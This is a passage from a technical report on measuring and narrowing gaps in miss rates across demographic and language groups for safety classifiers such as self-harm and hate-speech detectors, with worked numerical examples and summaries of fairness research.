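These results are consistent with the exchange argument. When scores are finely graded, moving the first review from one group to the other adds almost no expected misses, because the case that loses its review and the case that gains one have nearly the same risk. Each further move adds expected misses equal to the difference between the two groups' thresholds at that point. If moving 100 reviews leaves the thresholds at 31% and 29%, the difference averages about one percentage point over those moves, so the whole change adds about one expected miss.

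In the two-group example, by contrast, risk falls from 10% to 0.5% with nothing in between. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that parity caused them little loss because short lists kept the thresholds high, with many people in need just above and just below them. They expect larger losses when capacity is looser or when the features predict much less well for one group. In the example, the features predict much less well for B, whose top band contains only 10% of its harmful cases, compared with 41% for A. An operator can estimate the loss in advance by checking how risky the cases are that parity would add and remove.

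### Other ways to divide scarce reviews

Bachmat and Livni Navon show how much equalizing miss rates can increase total misses when a classifier is much more informative about one group than another. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 100 harmful cases. In the first group, the classifier gives a score of 50% to 200 people, who include all 100 harmful cases. In the second, it can't distinguish harmful cases from the rest, so it gives everyone a score of 1%. Reviewers can check 200 people across both groups.

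A common threshold assigns all 200 reviews to the first group, catching 100 harmful cases there and none in the second group. Miss-rate parity assigns 196 reviews to the second group, catching two harmful cases, and the other four to the first group, catching two more. Parity therefore reduces the total from 100 catches to four, with a miss rate of 98% in both groups. This ratio grows as the harm becomes rarer, and Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that it has no upper limit.

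They propose two less demanding rules. Proportional fairness, adapted from economics, maximizes the product of the numbers of harmful cases caught in each group when the groups are of equal size. It moves a review to the worse-served group only if that raises the group's catches by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Achievable equal opportunity compares each group's catches with the most reviewers could have caught by spending every review on that group, so harmful cases that nobody could have found with the available reviews no longer count against the operator.

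With two equal-sized groups, proportional fairness and achievable equal opportunity are both guaranteed to catch at least half as many harmful cases as a common threshold would. In the example with 200 reviews, each rule gives 100 reviews to each group and catches 51 harmful cases. In the earlier example with 1,600 reviews, proportional fairness would keep the common threshold, with 92 misses, while achievable equal opportunity would move about 172 reviews to group B and result in about 108 misses. Both rules would lead to far fewer misses than parity, but B's miss rate would stay at about 50%. The guarantee is also weak for a system meant to save lives, since it allows half the catches to be lost.

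### When people respond to the threshold

The exchange argument assumes that the operator's actions don't change the number of harmful cases. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people decide whether to commit a crime by comparing its rewards with the added risk of punishment. A court sees noisy evidence about each person and aims to minimize crime. The groups have different crime rates because they have different opportunities for legal work.

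In this model, the court does best by applying the same standard of evidence to everyone, which gives both groups equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates. A common threshold on the probability of guilt would require less evidence against members of the group with more crime. That would make individual verdicts more accurate, but people can't change their group's crime rate through their own choices, so using that rate in verdicts weakens their incentive to obey the law.

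The basic result requires evidence to be equally informative in both groups, so it may fail under presentation shift. The result also matters only where flags deter people. Someone who posts abuse may stop if bans become likely, and equal error rates might then leave a moderation team with fewer abusive posts to find. A person at risk of suicide is not weighing the chance of detection, so the original argument for a common threshold still applies to a self-harm detector.

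## Why miss rates differ, and how to measure the gap

The best response to a gap in miss rates depends on its cause. If a classifier doesn't recognize one group's idioms, better training can narrow the gap and catch more harm. If harm is rarer in one group, the gap can persist even with the best possible scores. And if the labels are wrong or the sample is small, the measured gap may not be real.

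Pfohl and colleagues worked out which gaps to expect from a model that makes the best possible use of its data. They also ran simulations with settings simple enough to work through by hand.

### When only the base rates differ

In one simulation, half of the first group's cases are harmful, compared with a tenth of the second group's. The model uses one feature, a number that averages 1 for harmful cases and −1 for harmless ones, with the same spread in both groups. Harm looks the same in both groups but is more common in the first, a difference Pfohl and colleagues call label shift.

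A group-blind model trained on equal numbers of cases from each group learns their average base rate, 30%. Its score reaches 50% when the feature is about 0.42, so with a 50% threshold it flags every case above that value. Harmful cases look the same in both groups, so the same share of them falls below 0.42 in each, and both miss rates are 28%. Harmless cases also look the same in both groups, so the false alarm rates are equal too. Under label shift, any group-blind model would have equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates across groups, however inaccurate it is.

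But the scores are miscalibrated, for the reason given in the previous section. Of the cases scored at 50%, about 70% are harmful in the first group and 21% in the second.

The best group-aware model combines the same evidence with each group's own base rate. It is calibrated, and it breaks parity. With 10,000 cases in each group, the two models compare as follows (the first group's rate comes first):

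| | Group-blind | Group-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 28% / 28% | 16% / 54% |
| False alarm rate | 8% / 8% | 16% / 2% |
| Total misses | 1,690 | 1,330 |
| Total false alarms | 1,080 | 950 |

The group-aware model makes fewer misses and fewer false positives overall, but misses in the second group nearly double, from about 280 to 540. An auditor who saw only the miss rates of 16% and 54% might conclude that the developers had neglected the second group, although the model already uses all the information the feature provides about that group.

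Few text classifiers fit this case exactly, because text usually reveals something about the writer. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the features identify the group almost perfectly, a group-blind model behaves like a group-aware one. So an operator can't assume that withholding group labels from a classifier will make its miss rates equal across groups.

### When harm looks different

In the simulation of presentation shift, half of the cases in each group are harmful. The feature works as before in the first group. In the second, harmful cases average 0 and harmless ones average 1, so a high value suggests that a case is harmful in the first group but harmless in the second.

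The best group-blind model flags everything above −0.5. It misses 7% of harmful cases in the first group and 31% in the second, where it also flags 93% of harmless cases. The best group-aware model flags high numbers in the first group and low ones in the second. This reduces the second group's false alarm rate to 31%, but the miss rates are still unequal, at 16% and 31%.

The gap remains because the harmful and harmless averages are two units apart in the first group but only one unit apart in the second, so harmful and harmless cases overlap more in the second group. More data of the same kind would not help. The operator would have to add a feature that separates the cases better, or equalize the miss rates by moving the thresholds, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

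### Depression in Black and White Americans' posts

Depression is a real example. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users who completed a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. The sample had equal numbers of Black and White participants, matched by age and gender.

Psychologists have long associated depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Rai and colleagues found this association in White participants but not in Black participants, who used these words more overall whether or not they were depressed. Five topics of negative emotion, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were also associated with the severity of depression only in White participants.

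The researchers then trained models to predict severity. When a model was trained on White participants' posts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with self-reported severity among other White participants and 0.13 among Black participants. Training on Black participants' posts instead left the correlation at 0.13 for Black participants, compared with 0.20 for White participants. These are correlations rather than miss rates, but a detector using such weak scores would have to flag a great many other users to find most depressed Black users.

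It is unclear why the models failed. In a Penn Medicine press release, Sunny Rai suggested that they might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts, or that stigma might keep signs of depression off social media. De Freitas (2024) replied in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that people may share such feelings only in private conversations, and that newer language models might detect signs that the older ones could not. If De Freitas is right, a chatbot's detector could have a much smaller gap than one that reads public posts.

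Later work gives this some support. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested models on transcripts of clinical interviews. An older type of model, fine-tuned on the interviews, caught 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed Black participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did best on Black participants and worst on White ones. When it was given one example, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of depressed people it caught and the share of other people it left unflagged) was 84% for Black participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants.

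However, the interviews included only nine depressed Black participants and three depressed Hispanic ones, so one person could change the miss rate by 11 percentage points for the Black group or 33 for the Hispanic group. The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared 20 repeated runs on the same small set of people. It shows that the model behaves consistently on those people, but gives little evidence of how it would behave on others.

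Language models may also associate depression with a fixed set of symptoms. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) prompted them to express symptoms as people from six countries, and found that they ranked the symptoms in much the same order for every country. That experiment tested how models imitate patients, though, not whether they can recognize them.

### Weighted evaluations

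Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to find out what explains a gap. The evaluator chooses a possible explanation, such as the scores, and weights the cases in the whole population so that their scores are distributed like those of one group. If the weighted population then has the same miss rate as that group, the distribution of scores explains the gap.

In the previous section's example with 1,600 reviews, the miss rate was 18% in group A and 50% in group B. Group B had 20 cases in the top score band, 380 in the middle and 9,600 at the bottom. If the evaluator reweights the whole population to match those counts, the bands contain 10, 38 and 48 harmful cases. Reviewers skip the bottom band, so the weighted miss rate is 48 out of 96, or 50%, the same as group B's. A given score therefore corresponds to the same rate of harm in both groups, and B's miss rate is higher because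 a larger share of its harmful cases have low scores.

An evaluator can also weight by the features to test whether cases that look alike are equally risky in every group. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data from California. Differences in features such as age and education explained much of the gap between racial groups when a model predicted who earned over $50,000, but less when it predicted who had public health insurance. Weighting by the true label is useful for measures such as accuracy, which mix harmful and harmless cases, but it can't change a miss rate, because every case in a miss rate has the same label.

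None of these tests establishes that the classifier is good. If B's bottom band contained the unrecognized idiom from the previous section, weighting by score would still explain the whole gap, even though B's miss rate would fall from 50% to 34% if the classifier learned the idiom. Similarly, if harm depends on the features in the same way in both groups, even a useless group-blind model will pass the test that weights by features.

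Comparing the classifier with people can help here. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages. (Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems.) The hateful statements contained no slurs or profanity, and the harmless ones resembled hate, for example by quoting it to condemn it. The researchers measured how often each system scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

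| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, a moderation model | 87% | 59% | 54% |
| Native speakers (balanced accuracy) | 99% | 86% | 92% |

Native speakers could usually recognize hate in Arabic and Hindi, so the text contained the information PolyGuard needed to detect it, but PolyGuard still missed it. Moving the threshold would help little, because when a system ranks cases almost at random, any threshold that catches more harm also flags nearly as large a share of harmless speech. More capable models did not solve the problem either. Going from the smallest model tested to a larger one in the same family raised the average from 65% to 81% across the other nine languages, but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi. The models may do better at judging requests to chatbots, the task their developers built them for.

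Safety classifiers don't always do worse in less widely spoken languages. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service on AI-written examples of scams, bullying and other harms. The service caught 89% of harmful cases in English and at least that share in Ukrainian and in mixed-language text. In 238 pairs of translated messages, it judged only the English version correctly four times and only the Ukrainian version seven times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Translated pairs make comparison easier because the content stays the same, but Sabadin and colleagues warn that translated text differs from the way people really speak.

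### Wrong labels

All of these comparisons depend on accurate labels. Suppose annotators label 150 posts from one group as harmful, but 50 of them are harmless remarks in a dialect that the annotators misread. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful posts and 10 of the 50 harmless ones:

| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless but labelled harmful | 50 | 10 | 40 |
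| Total labelled harmful | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The measured miss rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%, but the true rate is 10%. Most of the apparent misses are posts that the classifier correctly did not flag.

If another group has accurate labels and a miss rate of 10%, the operator will find a gap of 23 points where none exists. To close it by lowering the first group's threshold, the operator would have to flag 135 of the 150 posts. Since only 100 of the 150 are harmful, at least 35 of the group's harmless posts would be flagged, up from 10. Researchers have found biased labels of this kind in hate speech data.

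The size of the distortion follows a simple rule:

measured miss rate − true miss rate = share of "harmful" labels that are wrong × (share of harmful posts flagged − share of mislabelled posts flagged)

Here that is 1/3 × (90% − 20%), or 23 points. A classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of post will look worse by this measure. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) draws the related conclusion that when labelling errors differ between groups, a classifier that looks fair on the recorded labels will have unequal true error rates, and that the problem grows as the classifier becomes more accurate on those labels.

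Labeling errors can also hide a gap in miss rates. Suppose a group has 100 harmful cases but annotators recognize only the 60 most explicit ones. If the classifier catches 54 of those 60 and 6 of the other 40, its measured miss rate for the group is 10%, but its true miss rate is 40%. Something similar may happen in clinical data when officials record suicides as accidents.

One response is to use a standard that needs no labels, such as flagging the same share of every group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that thresholds set this way were more robust to mislabelling than thresholds set to equalize error rates. But equal flag rates ignore real differences in base rates, so they may lead to many misses.

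Another approach is to calculate the gap under a range of assumptions about the labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) did this for COMPAS. It assumed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that some of the white defendants' offences were missing from the records. Under most versions of this assumption, the disparities were larger than in the recorded data. Some versions eliminated a particular disparity, but none eliminated all of them.

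### Harm that never reaches the evaluator

The labelled cases must be representative as well as correctly labelled. In another of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of each group's harmless cases, but 50% of one group's harmful cases and only 25% of the other's. This could happen on a platform where victims in the second group rarely report abuse.

A model trained on these data will underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. A case with a true risk of 50% will score about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second, so an operator with a threshold of 30% would flag the first case but not the second. If the test data have the same flaw, the scores will look perfectly calibrated, and the evaluator can discover the problem only by learning how cases entered the data.

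The consequences depend on how cases are selected. If selection depends only on the features or the group, the best group-aware model remains calibrated for every group. If it depends only on whether the case is harmful, the scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If it depends on both harmfulness and group membership, neither guarantee holds.

If the evaluator is missing a random half of a group's harmful cases, the estimated miss rate is less precise but not biased. But the cases people report are probably more obvious than the ones they don't, so a classifier's miss rate on reported cases will look lower than it really is.

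Misses can go uncounted in the same way when a system has several stages. Barocas and colleagues give the example of software that must detect a face before it can identify the person. If the second step is tested only on photographs in which the software found a face, the test will overlook any group whose faces the software often fails to detect. Or suppose a keyword filter decides which messages a self-harm classifier scores, and it fails to pass on 40 of a group's 100 harmful messages. If the classifier misses six of the remaining 60, its miss rate is 10%, but the whole system's miss rate is 46%.

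Some people have no test cases. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) found that Arabic safety benchmarks test for text that a model should not produce. None of them tests whether a system detects a child's disclosure of abuse, including disclosures in dialect, in a mixture of Arabic and English, or in Arabic typed with Latin letters, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate for those children.

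### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers can easily find false alarms by checking the flagged cases. Misses are harder to find because reviewers have to read unflagged cases, almost all of which are harmless.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages will contain about one harmful message, and misses are even rarer. A million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones. A detector with a 30% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would miss 300 of these, leaving them among about 989,000 unflagged messages. A reviewer would have to read about 3,300 unflagged messages to find one miss, and about 99,000 to find thirty.

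The uncertainty in a miss rate depends on the number of known harmful cases, however many messages the evaluator has read. If a classifier misses a share m of n harmful cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

With 30 harmful cases and a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is 23 points. In one set of test cases reported in *SITO*, the service caught 19 of 28 harmful messages, a miss rate of 32% with a 95% interval from 18% to 51%.

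Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 harmful cases in each group. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding them would mean labeling about 320,000 randomly sampled messages per group, and small groups may not write that many.

Evaluators can save effort by reading more of the unflagged messages with high scores, where misses should be more common, and weighting the results to represent all messages. But if a group expresses harm in ways that the classifier doesn't recognize, the harmful messages it misses will be among those with the lowest scores. Suppose reviewers read the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and a random 1,000 of the remaining 979,000. Each harmful message in the random sample would represent 979 misses. Even if reviewers found none in that sample, it alone could not rule out almost 3,000 harmful messages among the 979,000.

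OpenAI says conversations about suicide are so rare that slight changes in how it measures them can greatly change its estimates. It therefore also tests its models on difficult conversations that it selects in advance, and cautions that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use. When tests like these are used to compare groups, one group's miss rate may be higher just because its test cases are harder.

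### Gaps that arise by chance

Comparing many groups creates another problem. Some group will always have the highest measured miss rate, even if the classifier serves everyone equally well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in every group and calculated the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst measured rates:

| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
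|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Miss rates are measured on known harmful cases. An evaluator with 100 such cases in each of ten languages should expect a gap of about nine points between the highest and lowest miss rates from chance alone.

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, does not solve this. It recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data and reports the range of results. Because the gap is the highest miss rate minus the lowest, it can't be negative, so chance differences never cancel out. In simulations with ten groups, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64–76% of the time when it was ten percentage points.

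Sabadin and colleagues recommend randomly shuffling the hits and misses among the groups many times, while keeping each group's size the same. The average gap in the shuffled data is the gap expected from chance, and the evaluator can report how far the real gap exceeds it. They also recommend reporting the miss rate of the worst-served group with its own interval. An evaluator needs about 200 harmful cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with a miss rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that group's miss rate is 15% instead, the evaluator needs about 800 per group.

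Barocas and colleagues call a search through many groups an exploratory evaluation, which can suggest a disparity but not establish it. An operator who finds a large gap this way should test that group again on new cases before changing the group's threshold. If the gap was due to chance and review capacity is fixed, giving the group more reviews will take them away from riskier cases in other groups, and total misses will rise.

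## Methods of narrowing the gap, and what each costs

An operator who has confirmed that a gap in miss rates is real can change the thresholds, which usually adds misses, or improve the scores, which can reduce them. This difference is easy to overlook because some methods retrain the whole classifier but achieve no more than new thresholds would.

### Reading a frontier

For any set of scores, an operator can work out the fewest misses possible at each size of gap. Plotted as a curve, these combinations form a Pareto frontier. The table gives the frontier for the earlier example with 1,600 reviews and two groups of 10,000 cases, before and after the classifier learns group B's unfamiliar idiom:

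| Largest gap allowed | Fewest misses, old scores | Fewest misses, new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 92 (gap of 32 points) | 87 (gap of 12 points) |
| 20 points | 117 | 87 |
| 10 points | 137 | 92 |
| 5 points | 147 | 103 |
| 0 points | 158 | 113 |

Moving down a column follows the frontier, and here each percentage point taken off the gap adds about two misses. Switching from the old scores to the new ones shifts the frontier itself. With the new scores, the operator can reduce the gap to 10 points with 92 misses, the same number the old scores produced with a gap of 32 points. Comparing a method with the frontier can also show that it is wasteful. For example, a method that used the old scores and left 150 misses with a 10-point gap would be a poor choice, because adjusting the thresholds alone would leave 137.

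Each point of the gap closed adds the same amount of total harm here because risk falls in large steps. With finely graded scores, closing the first points adds almost no harm. If the added harm per point then rises steadily, closing the first half of the gap adds a quarter as much harm as closing all of it.

### Separate thresholds after training

To set a threshold for each group, an operator needs the scores, true outcomes and group membership of a sample of past cases. Hardt and colleagues point out that summary statistics of these data are enough, so the operator does not have to retrain the model or see the underlying records. This method changes the flags but not the scores, so it moves the classifier along the frontier. The operator also has to know the group of every new case to apply the right threshold.

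Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender of equalizing error rates, using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. A miss here is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns down. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equalizing the miss rates of four racial groups reduced this to 92.8%, and equalizing the false alarm rates as well reduced it to 80.2%. Equalizing both rates costs more because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose scores are least informative.

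Researchers have since published many more elaborate methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier studies often treated thresholds unfairly because they compared thresholds that reached exact parity with methods that reached only partial parity, and because they started from models of different quality. To correct for both problems, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each dataset (50 versions of each of 20 methods), then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and gave it group thresholds for every permitted size of gap.

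In all 11 comparisons, which covered 11,000 models, the thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level, within the margin of error. However, in three of the five main datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. That method helped by producing better scores, and thresholds could then narrow the gap.

These results concern overall accuracy and a gap that includes both miss rates and false alarm rates. They come from tables of census and medical survey data, where standard methods probably already make nearly the best possible use of the features. Hardt and colleagues had proved that when scores are nearly optimal, adjusting thresholds is a nearly optimal way to reach parity. The scores of a text classifier that does not recognize a group's idioms are far from optimal, so the finding may not apply to it.

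### Penalties during training

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. A developer can add a penalty, so that training reduces this sum instead:

prediction error + weight × gap between groups

A larger weight gives a smaller gap and usually less accurate predictions. The developer needs group labels for the training data but not for new cases, which suits a system where the writer's group is unknown. Training this way can take much more computing, though. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, one popular method of building a parity constraint into training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

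Miss rates are hard to penalize directly, because a small change to the model either pushes a case across the threshold or leaves the count unchanged. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) instead compares the average scores of each group's true cases. This penalty does not need a fixed threshold, but equal average scores do not guarantee equal miss rates at the threshold the operator later chooses.

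With several groups, the developer must also decide how to combine the gaps. Suppose three groups of 9,000, 900 and 100 people have gaps of 2, 2 and 30 points compared with a reference group. Weighted by population, the average gap is 2.3 points, so training puts little weight on the smallest group's gap. A plain average gives 11.3 points, and taking the maximum gives 30. The kidney disease study compares all three approaches. Taking the maximum protects small groups best, but their gaps are also the most likely to be due to chance.

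### Rebalanced data and separate models

Developers can also change the training data. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes developers giving extra weight to one group's positive cases, or relabelling some of its negative cases as positive. Relabelling deliberately introduces label bias.

Reweighting can amount to a hidden change of threshold. In the two-group example, 0.5% of the cases in B's lowest band are harmful. If a group-aware model counts each of B's harmful cases 22 times, it will score that band at about 10%, the same as A's middle band, although reweighting adds no information about those cases. The scores are also no longer calibrated, so a reviewer who sees "10%" will overestimate the risk. Collecting new examples from the group can add information, because they may contain idioms missing from the classifier's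 training data.

A developer can also train a separate model for each group, if each group has enough harmful cases to learn from. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) tried this when predicting diabetes among 477,558 British people. Only 1.6% of them were Black and 2.1% Asian, so each group's model also used data from similar people in other groups. The separate models did about as well as a single model that included ethnicity as a predictor. A model without ethnicity did worse because it underestimated the risk for Asian and Black people.

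### Better features and labels

Better features and labels shift the frontier, as the idiom did in the table above. For a self-harm detector, developers could hire annotators who speak a group's dialect, or have the detector score a whole conversation instead of one message. The main expense is finding enough harmful cases to train on when harm is rare.

Hardt and colleagues advise using group thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option. They also argue that a parity requirement encourages investment in both. Without it, a lender maximizing profit may decide that assessing a small group well isn't worth the effort. Under parity, poor scores lower the lender's profits, and it can recover them by improving the scores.

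This argument is weaker for a safety classifier with fixed review capacity. Much of the harm from equalizing miss rates then falls on people in the better-served group whose cases reviewers no longer reach, and those people can't improve the classifier. The operator has a strong incentive to do so only if it cares about those misses or somebody holds it responsible for them.

### When the system does not know the group

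A safety classifier seldom knows a user's race, religion or first language, and in some fields the law limits the use of such information. American lenders, for example, may not base decisions explicitly on race or gender. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) examines how limiting the gap affects each group, both when the system can use group membership and when it can't. It studies the best possible classifier in each case, so its results don't depend on a particular training method.

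Under a group-aware system, the worse-served group's miss rate always falls or stays the same, while the better-served group's rises or stays the same. A stricter limit makes both changes larger. Precision also changes, because the system drops the better-served group's least certain flags and adds flags for the worse-served group that are less certain than its existing ones. A larger share of the worse-served group's flags are therefore wrong, and reviewers could start to take them less seriously.

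A group-blind system can only treat different kinds of message differently, and each kind may come from both groups. Suppose each group has 100 people at risk, and the operator considers two changes:

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 20 | 50 | 30 points |
| Stop flagging some messages in a style typical of A | 50 | 60 | 10 points |
| Start flagging some messages in an idiom typical of B | 15 | 25 | 10 points |

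The first change harms both groups, because ten of the people it stops flagging belong to B but write like members of A. Yang and colleagues call such people "masked" candidates. The second change helps both groups, because five people in A write like members of B. An auditor who measured only the gap would rate the two changes equally, although the first leaves 110 people undetected and the second leaves 40.

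The change that minimizes total harm depends on the data. If group B's idiom is also common in harmless messages, flagging it causes many false alarms, and removing flags from group A's style may do less harm. An operator who adds a parity penalty to a group-blind classifier should therefore compare each group's miss rate before and after.

### Guessing the group

The alternative is to infer the group, which requires a second classifier trained on cases whose group is known. Its accuracy depends on the kind of group. A post usually reveals its language and often the people it attacks, but it may reveal little about its author's race. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used language models to infer groups. The models identified gender from short biographies with a balanced accuracy of 99.6%, partly because biographies contain pronouns. For race in the COMPAS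 court records, balanced accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Group thresholds work less well when the system misidentifies users' groups. In the first example in this report, group A had 10,000 users and group B had 1,000, and B's miss rate was 50%. Suppose a lower threshold for B would reduce its miss rate to 20%, but the system recognizes only 70% of B's members. If its mistakes are unrelated to risk, B's miss rate falls only to 29%. If the system also misidentifies 10% of A's members as B's, the lower threshold applies to 1,000 people from A and 700 from B, so much of the extra reviewing goes to the wrong group.

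A company would also have to invade people's privacy by guessing the race or religion of those writing about suicide, and many would object. Guessing the language of a message is much less intrusive.

Xian and colleagues developed their method for closed language models, which a developer can query but not retrain. The developer first asks the model about both the label and the group, for example whether a comment is toxic and which religions it mentions. The model returns a probability for each possible answer. The developer corrects these probabilities using labelled examples, then trains a small classifier on them with a parity requirement.

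They tested this method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. The small classifiers generally offered better combinations of accuracy and parity than classifiers trained without a parity requirement. Leaving out the guesses about group usually made the results worse, but not for court records, where the guesses were poor, or for biographies, where the predicted occupation already revealed much about gender. It also made little difference for toxic comments. In the toxic comment test, they tried to equalize false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the method would equalize misses.

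The method suits a team with few labelled examples. On one income dataset, it did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but classifiers trained on the original data overtook it as the number grew. It needs several queries per message, and repeated sampling if the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. The method doesn't change the language model, so if the model's answers give no sign that an idiom signals danger, the small classifier can't recover that information.

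### A tolerance instead of exact parity

Since the last few points of a gap are often the most expensive to close, an operator may decide to tolerate a small one. Wu and colleagues propose choosing the classifier that minimizes

cost of a miss × (each group's miss rate × its share of the population), added up over the groups,

while no two groups' miss rates differ by more than a tolerance, τ. They give 5% as an example. In the two-group example, a tolerance of five points leaves 147 misses with the old scores, compared with 158 under exact parity.

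The formula needs two changes before a safety team could use it. It leaves out false alarms and any limit on reviews, so flagging everyone gives the best result. It also weights miss rates by each group's share of the population, so it doesn't track total misses. Groups A and B are equally large, so a one-point increase in either miss rate counts the same, although it means 2.4 more missed cases in A and about one more in B. Using each group's share of harmful cases instead would fix the weighting.

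Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, avoid the first problem by capping one kind of error, which they argue is easier to justify than assigning an exact weight to each kind of error. Applied to a safety classifier, their method would minimize misses while limiting both the false alarm rate and the gap in miss rates between groups. It sets thresholds strict enough that both limits will probably hold for new cases, not just in the sample.

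Wu and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. The designer usually knows in advance which group will be worse off, so a 5% tolerance in effect permits leaving that group 5% worse off. An operator should at least be able to explain its choice of tolerance.

With a tolerance, an auditor also needs strong evidence that the gap is larger than the tolerance before declaring a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes statistically detectable gaps from unacceptable ones. With enough data, an auditor may be certain that a one-point gap exists and still have no reason to object, because the gap is within the tolerance.

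### The worst-off group and subgroup net benefit

An operator can also try to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. Unlike parity, this goal never requires making one group worse off without helping another. But when review capacity is fixed, it can produce the same result as parity. In the two-group example, moving reviews from A to B lowers B's higher miss rate and raises A's until the two are equal, so the operator again ends up with a 46% miss rate in both groups and 158 misses.

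The outcome can be quite different if "worst-off" refers to harm instead of miss rates. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measure this with subgroup net benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + (λ / N) × [TP − FP × t / (1 − t)]

π is the group's base rate, N is its size, and TP and FP are its numbers of correct flags and false alarms. The threshold t is the break-even risk derived earlier, so t / (1 − t) is the loss from a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct flag. λ is the share of the harm that a correct flag prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody in it suffers the harm or receives a false alarm.

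The usual net benefit formula omits 1 − π because the base rate is the same whichever model a hospital chooses. But the base rate differs between groups. Without this term, a policy of helping nobody would score zero in every group, even though it does more harm where the disease is common.

Suppose that a flag in the two-group example prevents half the harm, and that 100 false alarms cancel out one correct flag. Under the common threshold with the old scores, group A has 200 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms, and group B has 48 and 352. Per 10,000 people, the subgroup net benefit is

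A: 9,756 + 0.5 × (200 − 10) = 9,851

B: 9,904 + 0.5 × (48 − 3.5) = 9,926

Group B has a much higher miss rate, but group A is worse off because harm is much more common there. Equalizing miss rates would move reviews from A to B, while a rule that helps the group with the lowest net benefit would not.

In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) studied a regulator that makes a bank equalize the benefits of its loans across groups, although the regulator doesn't know exactly how much people value the loans. They found that this rule can hurt the disadvantaged group if the regulator misidentifies which group is disadvantaged. If the regulator identifies it correctly, the rule helps that group even when the regulator's other estimates are wrong. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026)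 raises a related problem with averaging net benefit over a whole population when groups gain or lose different amounts from the same decision.

In the diabetes study, subgroup net benefit without any prevention programme was 9,380 per 10,000 for Asian people and 9,801 for white people. Using the model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,435 and 9,808. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the improvement for Asian people from 55 points to 23. Enrolling a random 5% of the population also narrowed the gap, but only because false alarms harmed both groups, and harmed the white group more.

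Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that, without a limit on capacity, an operator can choose the best model and threshold for each group. This maximizes both the overall benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group, but a limit can force a choice between the two. In their study of lung cancer screening, the worst-off group was the most deprived fifth of the population. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the policies on the frontier between these two goals differed by up to 4.2 points per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth, but by only 0.8 overall.

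The researchers call the overall differences very small, but the average combines larger gains and losses. A gain of 4.2 points for the most deprived fifth of the population would by itself raise the overall figure by 0.84 points. Because the overall figure fell by 0.8 points instead, everyone else must have lost about twice as much in total as that fifth gained.

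## Evidence from suicide-risk and other clinical tools

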